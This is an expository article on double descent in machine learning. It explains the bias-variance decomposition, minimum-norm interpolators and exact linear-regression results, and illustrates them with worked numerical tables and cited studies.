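# Double descent and the unimodal variance of interpolating estimators

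## Bias, variance and the interpolation threshold

Double descent is a pattern in how a predictive model's error on new data changes with the model's size. As models fit to the same training data get larger, their error often falls, climbs to a peak near the size at which a model first becomes able to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. Statistics textbooks long described only the first fall and the climb, and advised choosing a model size at the dip between them. Many neural networks predict well at sizes far past the peak, so the second fall matters when deciding how large a model to train.

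One explanation divides the error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain if one could average the predictions of models trained on many different training sets, and variance is the scatter of the individual models around that average. On this account, bias keeps falling as the model grows, while variance is unimodal, rising to one peak and then declining. Specialists still disagree about how much this explains. The book *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats double descent as largely a matter of variance, and Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe the point of exact fitting as a critical point where variance diverges. But *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (November 2026) starts from the premise that it is still unclear which component of the test loss produces the peak and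 why that component then falls again.

### Splitting the error

A training set consists of n examples, each pairing an input x with an output y. The output equals a true function of the input plus noise, y = f\*(x) + ε, where ε has mean zero and variance σ². A training procedure turns the n examples into a predictor f̂. Its test error is the average of (y − f̂(x))² over new examples. Even the true function would score σ² on this measure, because nothing can predict the noise in a new output. Excess risk leaves that part out. Writing E for an average,

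excess risk = E[(f̂(x) − f\*(x))²], and test error = σ² + excess risk.

The predictor f̂ depends on the random training set. Let f̄(x) be its average prediction at x over draws of the training set. Bias here means squared bias, the average over test inputs of (f̄(x) − f\*(x))². Variance is the average over test inputs and training sets of (f̂(x) − f̄(x))².

These two add up to the excess risk, and the proof takes a few lines. Start from

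f̂(x) − f\*(x) = [f̂(x) − f̄(x)] + [f̄(x) − f\*(x)].

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. Now average over training sets at one fixed x. The second bracket does not change from one training set to the next, and the first averages to zero by the definition of f̄, so the product vanishes. Averaging what remains over test inputs gives

excess risk = bias + variance.

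The argument doesn't depend on the model's size or how well it fits, so the identity holds on both sides of the peak. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, warns against confusing this decomposition with the bias-variance trade-off, which is a claim about how the two terms change as a model becomes more complex. That claim can be false, even though the decomposition follows from algebra.

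### The U-shaped curve

In the classical account, bias falls and variance rises as a model becomes more complex. A small model misses real structure in the data, and a large one fits accidents of the particular sample. The sum of bias and variance therefore traces a U, with the best model at the bottom. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat made this argument for neural networks in 1992. The standard textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* concludes that a model that fits its training data perfectly has overfitted and will usually predict badly on new data, as Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) note in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*.

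Curth uses nearest-neighbour prediction to show where the intuition comes from. The method predicts the average output of the k training examples closest to the input, so a smaller k gives a more complex model. Averaging k noisy outputs leaves a noise variance of σ²/k, which grows as k shrinks. Bias falls as k shrinks, provided the model is tested at the training inputs, because with k = 1 each input is its own nearest neighbour and the prediction there is right on average.

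At new inputs, bias does not always fall as complexity rises. The nearest training example is some distance away and may have a different true value, so the most complex model may not have the least bias. Curth simulated 100 training examples with five input variables and a nonlinear true function, and found that the bias itself was U-shaped. As k rose from 1 to about 10, making the model simpler, both bias and variance fell. This problem is far smaller than those typical of modern machine learning, so the premise that bias falls with complexity needs checking even in simple cases.

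### Where exact fitting begins

An interpolating estimator, or interpolator, is a fitted model with zero training error. It passes through every training point, so it also fits the noise in the data. The interpolation threshold is the smallest model size at which this is possible.

Linear regression is a simple example of the threshold. The model's prediction is a weighted sum of p input features, so fitting n examples exactly means solving n equations for p unknown coefficients. When p < n, there is in general no exact solution, and ordinary least squares gives the fit with the smallest squared error. When p = n, there is in general exactly one solution. When p > n, there are infinitely many, so the fitting procedure needs a rule for choosing one.

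The rule that most of the theory studies is the minimum-norm interpolator. Of all coefficient vectors that fit the data exactly, it is the shortest, where length means the square root of the sum of squared coefficients. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, relate it to ridge regression, which chooses the coefficient vector b to minimise

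(1/n) ‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖².

Here X is the table of training inputs, with one row per example, and λ is the ridge penalty, which controls how strongly long coefficient vectors are penalized. A positive λ shrinks the coefficients, so the model no longer fits the training data exactly. As λ goes to zero, the solution approaches the minimum-norm interpolator, which is therefore also called the ridgeless solution. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure also used to train neural networks, reaches the same solution when it starts from zero coefficients. It therefore favors short vectors without any penalty in the objective, an instance of implicit regularization.

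A small invented case shows how noise can cause large errors at the interpolation threshold. Two training examples have features (1, 1) and (1, 1.01). The true output equals the first feature, so both outputs should be 1, but noise raises the second to 1.1. With two features, the only exact fit has coefficients (−9, 10), because a gap of 0.01 in the second feature must account for a gap of 0.1 in the outputs. For a new input (1, 0), whose true output is 1, this fit predicts −9. Now add a third feature, irrelevant to the true output, that equals 1 in the first example and −1 in the second. Many exact fits then exist, and the one with the shortest coefficient vector is roughly (0.52, 0.53, −0.05). With the third feature set to zero, it predicts 0.52 for the same new input. This is still too low, because choosing the shortest vector shrinks the coefficients towards zero, but the prediction is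 much less sensitive to noise.

### Growing the model or growing the data

Researchers can reach the threshold by fixing the n training examples and enlarging the model, or by fixing the model and adding data. Enlarging the model takes it from below the threshold to far into the interpolating regime. A fixed model with p features interpolates while n is below p, so adding data moves it across the threshold into ordinary least squares. Many authors call the plot against n a learning curve and the plot against p a feature curve. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) cautions against confusing peaks in the two curves, though it notes that they are directly connected.

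The connection is easiest to see in linear regression, where risk depends mainly on the ratio of n to p. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, fixed p = 1,000 features, a true coefficient vector of length 1 and a noise level of σ = 0.1, and varied the number of examples n. His formulas for large p give an excess risk of 0.19 with 900 examples, about 1.0 with 990, and 0.01 with 2,000. The risk rises about fivefold between 900 and 990 examples because variance diverges at n = p, even though bias falls steadily as n approaches p.

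Such bad stretches also occur in practice. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) computed learning curves for 28 learning methods on 265 classification datasets and found that about 14% of the curves departed significantly from the smooth, steadily improving shape that most people assume. Peaks account for only part of that figure, which covers several kinds of irregularity. The share was about 38% for linear discriminant analysis and 28% for a multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network), but 1.5% for decision trees. For the Fisher classifier, a close relative of linear discriminant analysis, theory predicts that the peak is highest when the number of examples equals the number of input dimensions.

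### The curve that Belkin and colleagues published

In a 2019 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Belkin and his co-authors combined the U-shaped curve and the second fall into one picture, which they named double descent. Their evidence came from several families of models.

The random-feature experiments used two-layer networks whose first layer stays at its random initial values, so only the output layer is fitted to the data. The training set was 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and when several solutions fitted the data, the experiments used the one with the smallest norm. As features were added, test risk fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability. Past the peak, the risk dropped below its earlier minimum. The limit of infinitely many features, which amounts to regression with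 a similarity function between inputs, had lower test risk than every finite model. The same pattern appeared on photographs, house numbers, speech recordings and newsgroup texts.

The small neural networks had a single hidden layer, and training adjusted all of their weights. The training set was 4,000 MNIST images with 784 pixels each and 10 possible digits. A network with H hidden units has (784 + 1)H + 10(H + 1) = 795H + 10 parameters. Each image has ten target numbers, one per digit, so an exact fit must match 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 numbers. The peak occurred near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. The rule that fitting n examples with K outputs takes roughly n × K parameters also suggests why practitioners could miss the peak. ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in a thousand classes, would require something like a billion parameters, more than many networks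 of the time had.

The peak in that experiment may partly reflect how the networks were trained. Small networks are hard to train to their best possible fit, and a bad run can hide the curve, so Belkin and colleagues started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of the next smaller one. They started those above it from random weights, which means the training method changed exactly where the peak appears. When they repeated the MNIST experiment with random starts throughout, the curves became much noisier and the training loss no longer fell steadily, but the two descents were still visible. The change of method therefore cannot be the whole cause. The published network curves are averages over five runs.

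For random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, the researchers increased the number of leaves per tree up to the threshold and the number of trees past it. The resulting curve shows double descent, but its horizontal axis switches from one way of enlarging a model to another. Curth and two co-authors argued in 2023 that such switches cause the second descent in the examples without deep networks.

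To explain double descent, Belkin and colleagues proposed that larger model families contain smoother interpolators. They fitted ten data points exactly with 40 random features and again with 4,000. The scaled length of the coefficient vector dropped from about 695 to about 159, and the fitted curve became visibly smoother. In their random-feature experiments, the length peaked at the interpolation threshold and declined beyond it. They measured test risk, training risk and coefficient length, but did not measure bias and variance separately, so their curves cannot show which of the two causes the peak in test risk.

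Double descent also occurs outside deep networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) demonstrates it in both a linear random-feature model and a ResNet, a standard deep image classifier. A satisfactory explanation should therefore apply to linear models as well.

### Earlier sightings

Belkin and his co-authors suggested that the peak had escaped notice because it is narrow, statisticians usually worked with a small fixed set of features, and ridge penalties and early stopping flatten it. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* that other researchers had noticed it earlier. Vallet and colleagues showed the pattern in learning curves in 1989, using minimum-norm linear regression as a classifier on artificial data. Opper and colleagues gave a first theoretical result in 1990, proving that in certain settings the minimum-norm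 solution improves immediately on either side of n = p. In 1998 Skurichina and Duin improved a classifier at the threshold by adding random features, and in 2000 Duin published feature curves on real data much like the 2019 ones. Loog and colleagues also point to methods that showed no peak in these older studies, such as the linear support vector machine, and grant that the 2019 paper went significantly further by covering two-layer networks and random forests.

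Curth adds a different kind of reason. Much of classical statistics measured error at the training inputs with freshly drawn outputs, and a second descent cannot occur on that measure. An interpolator predicts f\*(xᵢ) + εᵢ at training input xᵢ, the new output there is f\*(xᵢ) + εᵢ′, and the squared difference between the two independent noise terms averages 2σ². Every interpolator therefore has an expected error of exactly 2σ², whatever its size, so the error curve is flat from the threshold onward. The online notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) makes the same calculation and notes that interpolators differ in error only when the inputs are redrawn too.

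### Falling bias plus unimodal variance

In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) proposed the explanation sketched at the start. If bias falls steadily while variance rises and then falls, the shape of their sum depends on which term dominates at each model size. In the invented numbers below, bias and the shape of the variance curve stay the same, and only the scale of the variance changes, as it might when the training labels become noisier.

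| Model size | Bias | Variance V | Bias + V | Bias + 4V | Bias + 20V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 51 | 54 | 70 |
| 2 | 30 | 3 | 33 | 42 | 90 |
| 3 | 22 | 10 | 32 | 62 | 222 |
| 4 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 34 | 98 |
| 5 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 23 | 55 |
| 6 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 17 | 33 |

When variance is small, risk only falls as size increases. With four times that variance, risk falls from 54 to 42, rises to 62 and then falls to 17, which is double descent. At twenty times, variance dominates and risk follows a bell-shaped curve. In all three columns, risk rises between two sizes exactly when variance increases by more than bias decreases. Between sizes 2 and 3, for example, bias decreases by 8 while 4V increases by 28.

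Under the hypothesis, bias and variance both fall past the variance peak, so the risk cannot rise again. An error curve that turned upward a second time at large sizes would contradict the hypothesis, at least for that model. Seeing double descent does not confirm that bias falls steadily, because a bias that peaked at the threshold together with the variance would produce a similar error curve. Confirming it requires measuring bias and variance separately.

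In some cases the bias rises. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports double descent in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In the accompanying theory, variance diverges at the threshold as expected, but the bias falls at first and then starts to grow before the peak. At large sizes, bias and variance contribute comparably to the remaining error. Whether such a result conflicts with steadily falling bias depends partly on how bias is defined, which is less settled than the algebra above suggests.

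### Fixed-design and random-design decompositions

The proof that excess risk is the sum of bias and variance did not specify what varies when one averages over training sets. Let X denote all n training inputs. The random-design decomposition averages over both X and the noise in the outputs, while the fixed-design decomposition holds X fixed and averages only over the noise. Much of the exact theory uses the fixed design because its formulas are simpler. Measurements on neural networks mostly use the random design, because one can retrain on other examples, but datasets seldom include a second, independently noisy label for the same image.

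Write f̄_X(x) for the average prediction at x over the noise alone, with X fixed. The fixed-design bias is the squared gap between f̄_X and the truth, and the fixed-design variance is the scatter of f̂ around f̄_X. When X varies, f̄_X(x) varies with it, and its average over X is the overall average f̄(x). So the earlier identity applies again, this time to f̄_X in place of f̂:

E_X[(f̄_X(x) − f\*(x))²] = (f̄(x) − f\*(x))² + Var_X[f̄_X(x)].

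After averaging over test inputs, the left side is the fixed-design bias averaged over X, and the right side is the random-design bias plus T, the variance that comes from the training inputs. Since T cannot be negative, the averaged fixed-design bias is never smaller than the random-design bias. The two are equal only when the noise-averaged prediction does not depend on the training inputs.

The total stays the same because T reappears in the other term. The scatter of f̂ around the overall average f̄ consists of its scatter around f̄_X plus the scatter of f̄_X around f̄. Therefore

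fixed-design bias = random-design bias + T,
random-design variance = fixed-design variance + T,

and T cancels from the sum. This equality holds in expectation over X. For one particular set of inputs the excess risk can lie above or below the average, although in large linear regressions a single draw already comes very close.

In linear regression past the threshold, the split between bias and variance depends on whether X is fixed or redrawn. Suppose the model includes all p true features, which are uncorrelated and equally scaled, and let r² be the squared length of the true coefficient vector. Hastie and colleagues fix X and obtain a bias of r²(1 − n/p). Nakkiran redraws X and obtains a bias of r²(1 − n/p)² and an extra variance term of r²(n/p)(1 − n/p), which together equal the fixed-X bias. With twice as many features as examples and r² = 1, the bias is 0.5 when X is fixed, while the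 bias and the extra variance are 0.25 each when X is redrawn. Noise in the outputs adds σ²n/(p − n) to the variance in both cases.

Without noise, the minimum-norm solution recovers only the part of the true coefficient vector that lies in the n directions spanned by the training inputs. For a given X, the missing part counts as bias. Another draw of X spans other directions, so a different part is missing, and averaging over draws cancels some of these errors. The part that cancels counts as variance under the random design.

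Yang and colleagues use this distinction to reconcile their measurements, which used the random design, with earlier theory, which used the fixed design and found peaks in both bias and variance. Their paper states the ordering correctly where it defines the two decompositions but reverses it, apparently by mistake, in the theoretical part. In that part the random first-layer weights vary as well as the data, so their effect also counts as variance, by the same reasoning that moved T, and the bias can only shrink further.

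The older literature uses the same words differently. In *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, Rosset and Tibshirani (2017) use "Fixed-X" to mean that the test inputs coincide with the training inputs, where every interpolator has error 2σ². Their "Random-X" error is the error at new inputs, but they split it into bias and variance conditionally on the training inputs. Their Random-X bias and variance are therefore the fixed-design bias and variance defined here, averaged over X.

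## Exact results for linear regression

In linear regression, a few lines of algebra show how noise in the training outputs becomes error on new inputs. Bias and variance both have exact formulas, so linear regression is a good place to test the account of falling bias and unimodal variance. Hastie and colleagues derived the formulas with the training inputs held fixed, and Nakkiran did so with new inputs in every training set. In both cases, variance peaks at the interpolation threshold. The formulas give less support to the idea that bias keeps falling, because whether it does depends on what the added features contain.

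### How noise reaches the coefficients

Write β for the true coefficient vector and ε for the vector of output noise, so that y = Xβ + ε, where X is again the table of training inputs. The minimum-norm solution is b = X⁺y, where X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, a generalization of the matrix inverse to tables that are not square. Substituting for y gives

b = X⁺Xβ + X⁺ε.

The term X⁺Xβ is the part of β that lies in the directions spanned by the training inputs. With at least as many examples as features, the inputs generally span every direction, so this term equals β and there is no bias. The term X⁺ε comes from the noise, and its spread is the variance.

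Suppose new inputs have mean zero and covariance Σ, and let Σ̂ = XᵀX/n be the covariance estimated from the training inputs. For fixed X, the noise term has covariance (σ²/n)Σ̂⁺. An error e in the coefficients costs eᵀΣe in squared prediction error, averaged over new inputs. Hastie and colleagues therefore start from

fixed-design variance = (σ²/n) · Tr(Σ̂⁺Σ),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If the features are uncorrelated and have unit variance (the isotropic case, Σ = I), this is σ² times the sum of 1/s² over the nonzero singular values s of X. A singular value measures how much the training inputs vary, in total, along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If the inputs barely vary along some direction, s is tiny and 1/s² is enormous.

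In the invented two-example case from the previous section, the singular values of X are about 2.0 and 0.005. Their inverse squares add up to about 40,000, so the total variance of the coefficients is about 40,000σ². Adding the irrelevant third feature raises the small singular value to 1.4 and leaves the large one unchanged, which reduces the total variance to about 0.75σ².

Extra features can also shorten the shortest coefficient vector that fits the data exactly, and they never lengthen it. Any vector that fits the data with two features still fits it with three if the new coefficient is zero. In the example, the squared length of the shortest exact fit falls from 181 to about 0.55.

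### Why small singular values appear at the threshold

When p ≥ n, the sum of 1/s² equals the sum of 1/d² over the n training inputs, where d is an input's distance from the subspace that the other n − 1 inputs span. An input that is nearly a linear combination of the others has a tiny d, and fitting its noisy output exactly takes very large coefficients.

For isotropic Gaussian inputs, there are p − n + 1 directions orthogonal to the span of any n − 1 inputs, and each adds 1 on average to the squared distance from the remaining input to that span. With 100 features, the average squared distance is 51 when n = 50, 3 when n = 98 and 1 when n = 100, while the input's own squared length is about 100. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2020) uses the distribution of this squared distance to derive an exact result for finite n and p. The average of 1/distance²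 is 1/(p − n − 1), so the noise contributes σ²n/(p − n − 1) to the variance. For n > p, the same argument with rows and columns exchanged gives σ²p/(n − p − 1). When n and p differ by at most 1, the average is infinite because distances very close to zero are too common.

Nakkiran uses a simple example to show how adding one training example can shrink the smallest nonzero singular value. Suppose p − 1 examples lie along separate axes, each with length p, so that every nonzero singular value equals p. If an ordinary Gaussian example is added, most of its length lies in directions the earlier examples already cover, and only a small part lies in the one new direction. The smallest nonzero singular value then falls from p to less than a constant.

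Small singular values alone don't produce a peak. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, wrote the variance part of the error at a single test input x as

Σ (1/s) · (x·v) · (u·E),

where the sum runs over the singular values s. Here v is the direction in feature space that belongs to s, u is the matching direction among the training examples, and E collects the errors that even the best linear model would make on the training outputs. A large error needs a small s, a test input that extends along v, and errors in the training outputs that line up with u. If any of the three is missing, the product stays small.

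Schaeffer and colleagues found a sharp spike in test error at the threshold in three ordinary tabular datasets, on life expectancy, California housing and diabetes. *Double Descent Demystified*, the later web version in ICLR Blogposts, describes experiments that remove each factor in turn. Setting small singular values to zero shrank or removed the spike, and so did projecting the test inputs onto the directions where the training inputs varied most. Replacing every output with the prediction of a linear model fitted to the full dataset also removed the spike. Aligning the training errors with the weakest direction raised test error by one to three orders of magnitude but left the training error unchanged. These interventions are stronger evidence for the mechanism than the peak's location at p = n.

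The errors E need not be random. They can also come from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship or from leaving out a feature, and either can produce a peak in data without label noise.

### When the model contains every true feature

Hastie and colleagues let n and p grow together with a fixed ratio γ = p/n. They assumed independent features with mean zero and unit variance, and a true coefficient vector of squared length r² that uses all p features. The excess risk then converges to

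σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,
r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

Below the threshold, the risk is all variance, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Above the threshold, the variance is σ²/(γ − 1), which falls as γ increases, while the bias, r²(1 − 1/γ), rises from zero towards r². The bias rises because the n training inputs determine a smaller share of β as p grows.

In the simplest exact model, bias increases past the threshold, so the second descent comes entirely from variance. If the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), r²/σ², is above 1, the risk reaches a local minimum at γ = √SNR/(√SNR − 1) and then climbs back towards r², the risk of always predicting zero. With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the local minimum is about 3.5, at p = 1.8n. If SNR is 1 or less, the risk keeps falling as γ grows but never drops below r². In both cases the lowest risk is on the underparametrized side.

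However, each value of γ on this curve stands for a different problem, because the number of true features grows with the model while r² stays the same. If the model grows while the problem stays fixed, the bias can behave differently.

The squared length of the solution tends to r² + σ²γ/(1 − γ) below the threshold and r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1) above it, so it also diverges at γ = 1 and then shrinks. Han and Xu (2026) made this implicit regularization precise in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators*. They proved that the minimum-norm interpolator behaves like a ridge estimator with a positive penalty τ in a simpler problem with one noisy observation of each coefficient (more generally, of β after scaling by the feature covariance). For isotropic features, their equation for τ reduces to n/p = 1/(1 + τ), so τ = γ − 1. This penalty is zero at the threshold, where regularization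 would help most, and grows in proportion to the number of features beyond n. On average, the interpolator multiplies every true coefficient by n/p.

### Adding examples to a fixed model

With the number of features fixed, the formulas describe a single problem with a growing training set. With isotropic Gaussian features and redrawn training inputs, the random-design formulas from the previous section apply for n below p, now with the exact finite-size noise term:

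bias = r²(1 − n/p)²,
variance = r²(n/p)(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1).

For n above p, the bias is zero and the variance is σ²p/(n − p − 1). The numbers below are for p = 100, r² = 5 and σ² = 1, with the two variance terms shown separately.

| n | Bias | Variance from the inputs | Variance from the noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.05 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.02 | 3.5 |
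| 90 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| 98 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 98.0 | 98 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 1.01 | 1.0 |

The excess risk left of the peak is lowest at about 55 examples, where it is 3.5. Right of the peak, it doesn't fall to that level again until there are 130 examples. The bias never contributes to the rise in risk, because adding an example never shrinks the subspace that the data span.

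Is the variance here unimodal? In the example it is, but not for every SNR. Let t = n/p, and let n and p be large enough that the −1 in the denominators no longer matters. Below the threshold the variance is

V(t) = r²t(1 − t) + σ²t/(1 − t).

The part due to the inputs is a hump centred on t = 1/2, and the part due to noise climbs to infinity at t = 1. Differentiating and writing u = 1 − t gives

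V′ = r²(2u − 1) + σ²/u².

The variance V falls wherever V′ < 0, which means SNR · u²(1 − 2u) > 1. The function u²(1 − 2u) has a maximum of 1/27 at u = 1/3. So if SNR is at most 27, V rises all the way to the threshold. If SNR is above 27, V falls over a range around t = 2/3 and has two peaks, a low one well before the threshold and the divergence at the threshold.

Nakkiran's example from the previous section, with 1,000 features, has an SNR of 100. Its variance rises to about 0.26 near 520 examples, dips to about 0.18 near 890, and then rises sharply. The low hump is visible only if variance is measured separately from the test error. The bias, r²(1 − t)², falls faster than the hump, r²t(1 − t), rises, and their sum, r²(1 − t), falls linearly in t.

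The hump also depends on the choice of decomposition. With the inputs held fixed, r²t(1 − t) counts as bias, and the variance is σ²t/(1 − t), which has a single peak at every SNR. The same model and data can therefore have a unimodal variance under the fixed design and a bimodal variance under the random design, although the test error is identical.

### Adding features to a fixed problem

To isolate the effect of model size, the true function must stay fixed while the model grows. Suppose the output depends on d independent Gaussian features, each with squared coefficient r²/d. The model uses p of them, and d is larger than n. This is close to the set-up of Belkin and colleagues, who chose the p features at random.

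A feature that the model omits still affects the outputs. Since the features are independent, the model cannot distinguish this influence from label noise, so the effective noise variance is

σ² + r²(1 − p/d).

Redrawing all the inputs, the bias has two ingredients. An omitted feature contributes its full squared coefficient. An included feature contributes nothing for p ≤ n, and (1 − n/p)² times its squared coefficient beyond that. Adding these up gives

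bias = r²(1 − p/d) for p ≤ n,
bias = r²(1 − 2n/d + n²/(pd)) for p ≥ n.

The two expressions agree at p = n, and both fall as p grows. Now the bias does decrease past the threshold, because a new feature adds signal that the model lacked, and this gain outweighs the dilution. Below the threshold, the variance is the effective noise times p/(n − p − 1). Above it, the variance is the effective noise times n/(p − n − 1), plus r²(n/d)(1 − n/p) from the inputs. The table uses the values that Belkin and colleagues plotted, n = 40, d = 100, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04.

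| p | Bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 1.22 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 2.47 | 3.17 |
| 38 | 0.62 | 25.1 | 25.7 |
| 42 | 0.58 | 24.8 | 25.4 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 2.48 | 3.00 |
| 60 | 0.47 | 1.06 | 1.53 |
| 80 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

In this linear model, as Yang and colleagues proposed for neural networks, the bias falls steadily as p grows and the variance has one peak. Differentiating the large-size formulas shows that the variance falls from the threshold to p = d at any SNR, so there is no second peak. However, the classical first descent is missing. The excess risk is 1 with no features, and adding the first few raises it because each carries only a hundredth of the signal. The risk falls below 1 only far past the threshold.

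The peak appears even without label noise. With σ = 0, the variance is still about 23.6 at p = 38 and 23.2 at p = 42, because the omitted features act as noise. Belkin and colleagues also found a peak in a second noise-free model, built from randomly chosen waves on a circle.

The split of the noise-free peak between bias and variance again depends on how they are defined. At p = 42 and σ = 0, the excess risk is 23.8. If training redraws all the inputs, 0.58 of this is bias and the rest is variance. If all d features of the training inputs stay fixed, nothing random remains, and the entire 23.8 is bias. Hastie and colleagues fixed the features that the model uses and redrew those it omits, which gives a bias of 0.60 and a "misspecification variance" of 23.2. Past the threshold, the bias under their definition stays at r²(1 − n/d), whereas it falls from 0.60 to 0.36 when all the inputs are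 redrawn.

The results above assume that the modeller cannot tell good features from bad ones. Belkin and colleagues contrast this with "prescient" selection, in which the most useful features enter first. If the squared coefficients fall off as 1/j² and the other values stay the same, the excess risk is lowest at about 14 features, where it is 0.08, compared with 0.63 with all 100. The second descent still happens, but it ends far above the first minimum. A large interpolating model is the better choice when the useful features are many, weak and hard to identify.

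### Diminishing returns and hidden factors

Real features rarely contribute equally. Hastie and colleagues also considered the case where each added feature contributes less than the last, so that the share of the signal missing from the model shrinks as (1 + γ)^(−a) for some a > 0. If SNR exceeds 1 and a is at most 1 + 1/SNR, the lowest risk occurs past the interpolation threshold. With r² = 5, σ² = 1 and a = 1, their formula gives a minimum of about 4.6 near p = 5n, compared with 5 for predicting zero everywhere. This improvement is small, and the risk rises again as p grows further.

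They say that in such models the bias can fall past the threshold, provided p is not too far beyond it. This is true of the random-design bias, for which the inputs are redrawn. With a = 1, it falls from 0.50r² at the threshold to 0.46r² at p = 1.37n and rises afterwards. The claim fails for their own decomposition, in which the bias terms add up to r²(1 − κ/γ), where κ is the share of the signal captured. That sum falls only if κ grows faster than in proportion to p, which can't happen because κ has diminishing returns in p.

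The latent-space model of Hastie and colleagues comes closer to the behavior of large networks. The output depends on d unobserved variables, and the regression uses p ≥ d features, each a random combination of those hidden variables plus independent noise. With many features the noise averages out, so regression on the features approaches regression on the hidden variables. Simulations with 20 hidden variables, averaged over 100 runs, matched their formula. Past the threshold, the risk fell steadily and was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features.

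The latent-space model differs from the isotropic case because its true coefficients lie along the few directions in which the features vary most. The interpolator therefore recovers the signal first and fits the noise along the remaining directions, where it is harmless. If the coefficients are spread evenly over all directions, unequal feature variances change only the details of the risk curve. The variance peaks at p = n in both cases.

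### Tuning the ridge penalty

All of these results assume a penalty of zero. A ridge penalty reduces the effect of small singular values by replacing the factor 1/s, which amplifies the noise, with s/(s² + L), where L is the penalty on the raw sum of squared errors (L = nλ in the notation of the previous section). With L = 20, the factor for s = 0.1 falls from 10 to 0.005, while the factor for s = 10 falls only from 0.1 to 0.083. The penalty nearly eliminates the weak directions and changes the strong ones little, but it adds a little bias.

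Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that the right penalty removes the peak in sample size entirely, at any finite n and p, for isotropic Gaussian inputs and a true linear function. Their argument is short. Each of the p singular values (counting zeros for directions that the data never reach) contributes

(L²r²/p + σ²s²)/(s² + L)²

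to the expected excess risk, with the L² term for bias and the σ² term for variance. For every s, this is smallest at the same penalty, L = pσ²/r². So the best penalty doesn't depend on the singular values or on the number of examples, and each contribution becomes σ²/(s² + pσ²/r²). A new example can raise singular values but never lower them, and every contribution shrinks as s grows. More data therefore cannot hurt. The same holds for any larger penalty kept fixed as data arrive.

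In the example with p = 100 and r² = 5, the best penalty is L = 20. With this penalty, the large-size formula of Hastie and colleagues gives excess risks of about 4.6 at n = 10, 3.1 at n = 50, 2.0 at n = 90, 1.8 at n = 98, 1.6 at n = 110 and 0.74 at n = 200. Without the penalty, the excess risk at n = 98 was 98. At n = 10 the penalty makes almost no difference, because the interpolator's hidden penalty is already strong there.

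Computing L = pσ²/r² directly requires knowing the noise level and the signal strength. Hastie and colleagues proved that choosing the penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training example from a fit to the others, does equally well in the large-size limit. Han and Xu extended this result to other common forms of cross-validation and to most true coefficient vectors under general feature covariances. Ordinary statistical practice can therefore avoid the peak at the threshold in linear regression, so a peak in an experiment partly reflects the decision not to regularize.

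Whether larger models remain better under tuned ridge depends on the features. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that larger models are never worse when fit to a random projection of the inputs onto p dimensions. Hastie and colleagues found that when each new feature adds less signal than the last, the best tuned model has p near n, where the unpenalized model is at its worst. The later features add dimensions but hardly any signal, and a penalty that treats all coefficients alike cannot suppress them without also shrinking the useful coefficients. In the latent-space model, the tuned risk falls steadily with p, and for large p the best penalty is zero even though the outputs are noisy. The noise in the features already acts as a penalty, because it adds a nearly constant amount to every squared singular value.

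The guarantee for sample size also has limits. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a case with non-Gaussian inputs and input-dependent noise in which more data can increase the test error even with the best ridge penalty. They conjectured that the guarantee holds for Gaussian inputs with unequal variances, and checked a sufficient condition numerically.

### Several peaks in one model

The variance can have several peaks with fixed inputs as well as with random ones. The standard theory assumes that every example varies along every direction, so X can become nearly singular only at p = n. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent*.

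In the simplest case, half the examples vary only in the features of group A, which make up 70% of all features, and the other half vary only in the features of group B. The fit then splits into two separate regressions, each with its own threshold. Group A has as many features as examples at p = 0.71n and group B at p = 1.67n, so the variance peaks at these two points and not at p = n.

Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of each training example, creates a similar pattern. Huang and colleagues took 100 examples, made five copies of each, and shuffled the features at random within blocks of two or three. Shuffling a block leaves its sum unchanged, so the five copies of an example have the same block sums and differ only in the order of the values within each block.

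With n original examples and blocks of two, there are only n independent measurements of the p/2 block sums, however many copies one makes, so the threshold for the sums is at p = 2n. Comparisons between copies give four measurements per example of the p/2 differences within blocks, which puts the threshold for the differences at p = 8n. In the simulations, test error had a single peak with the original data and more than one with the augmented data.

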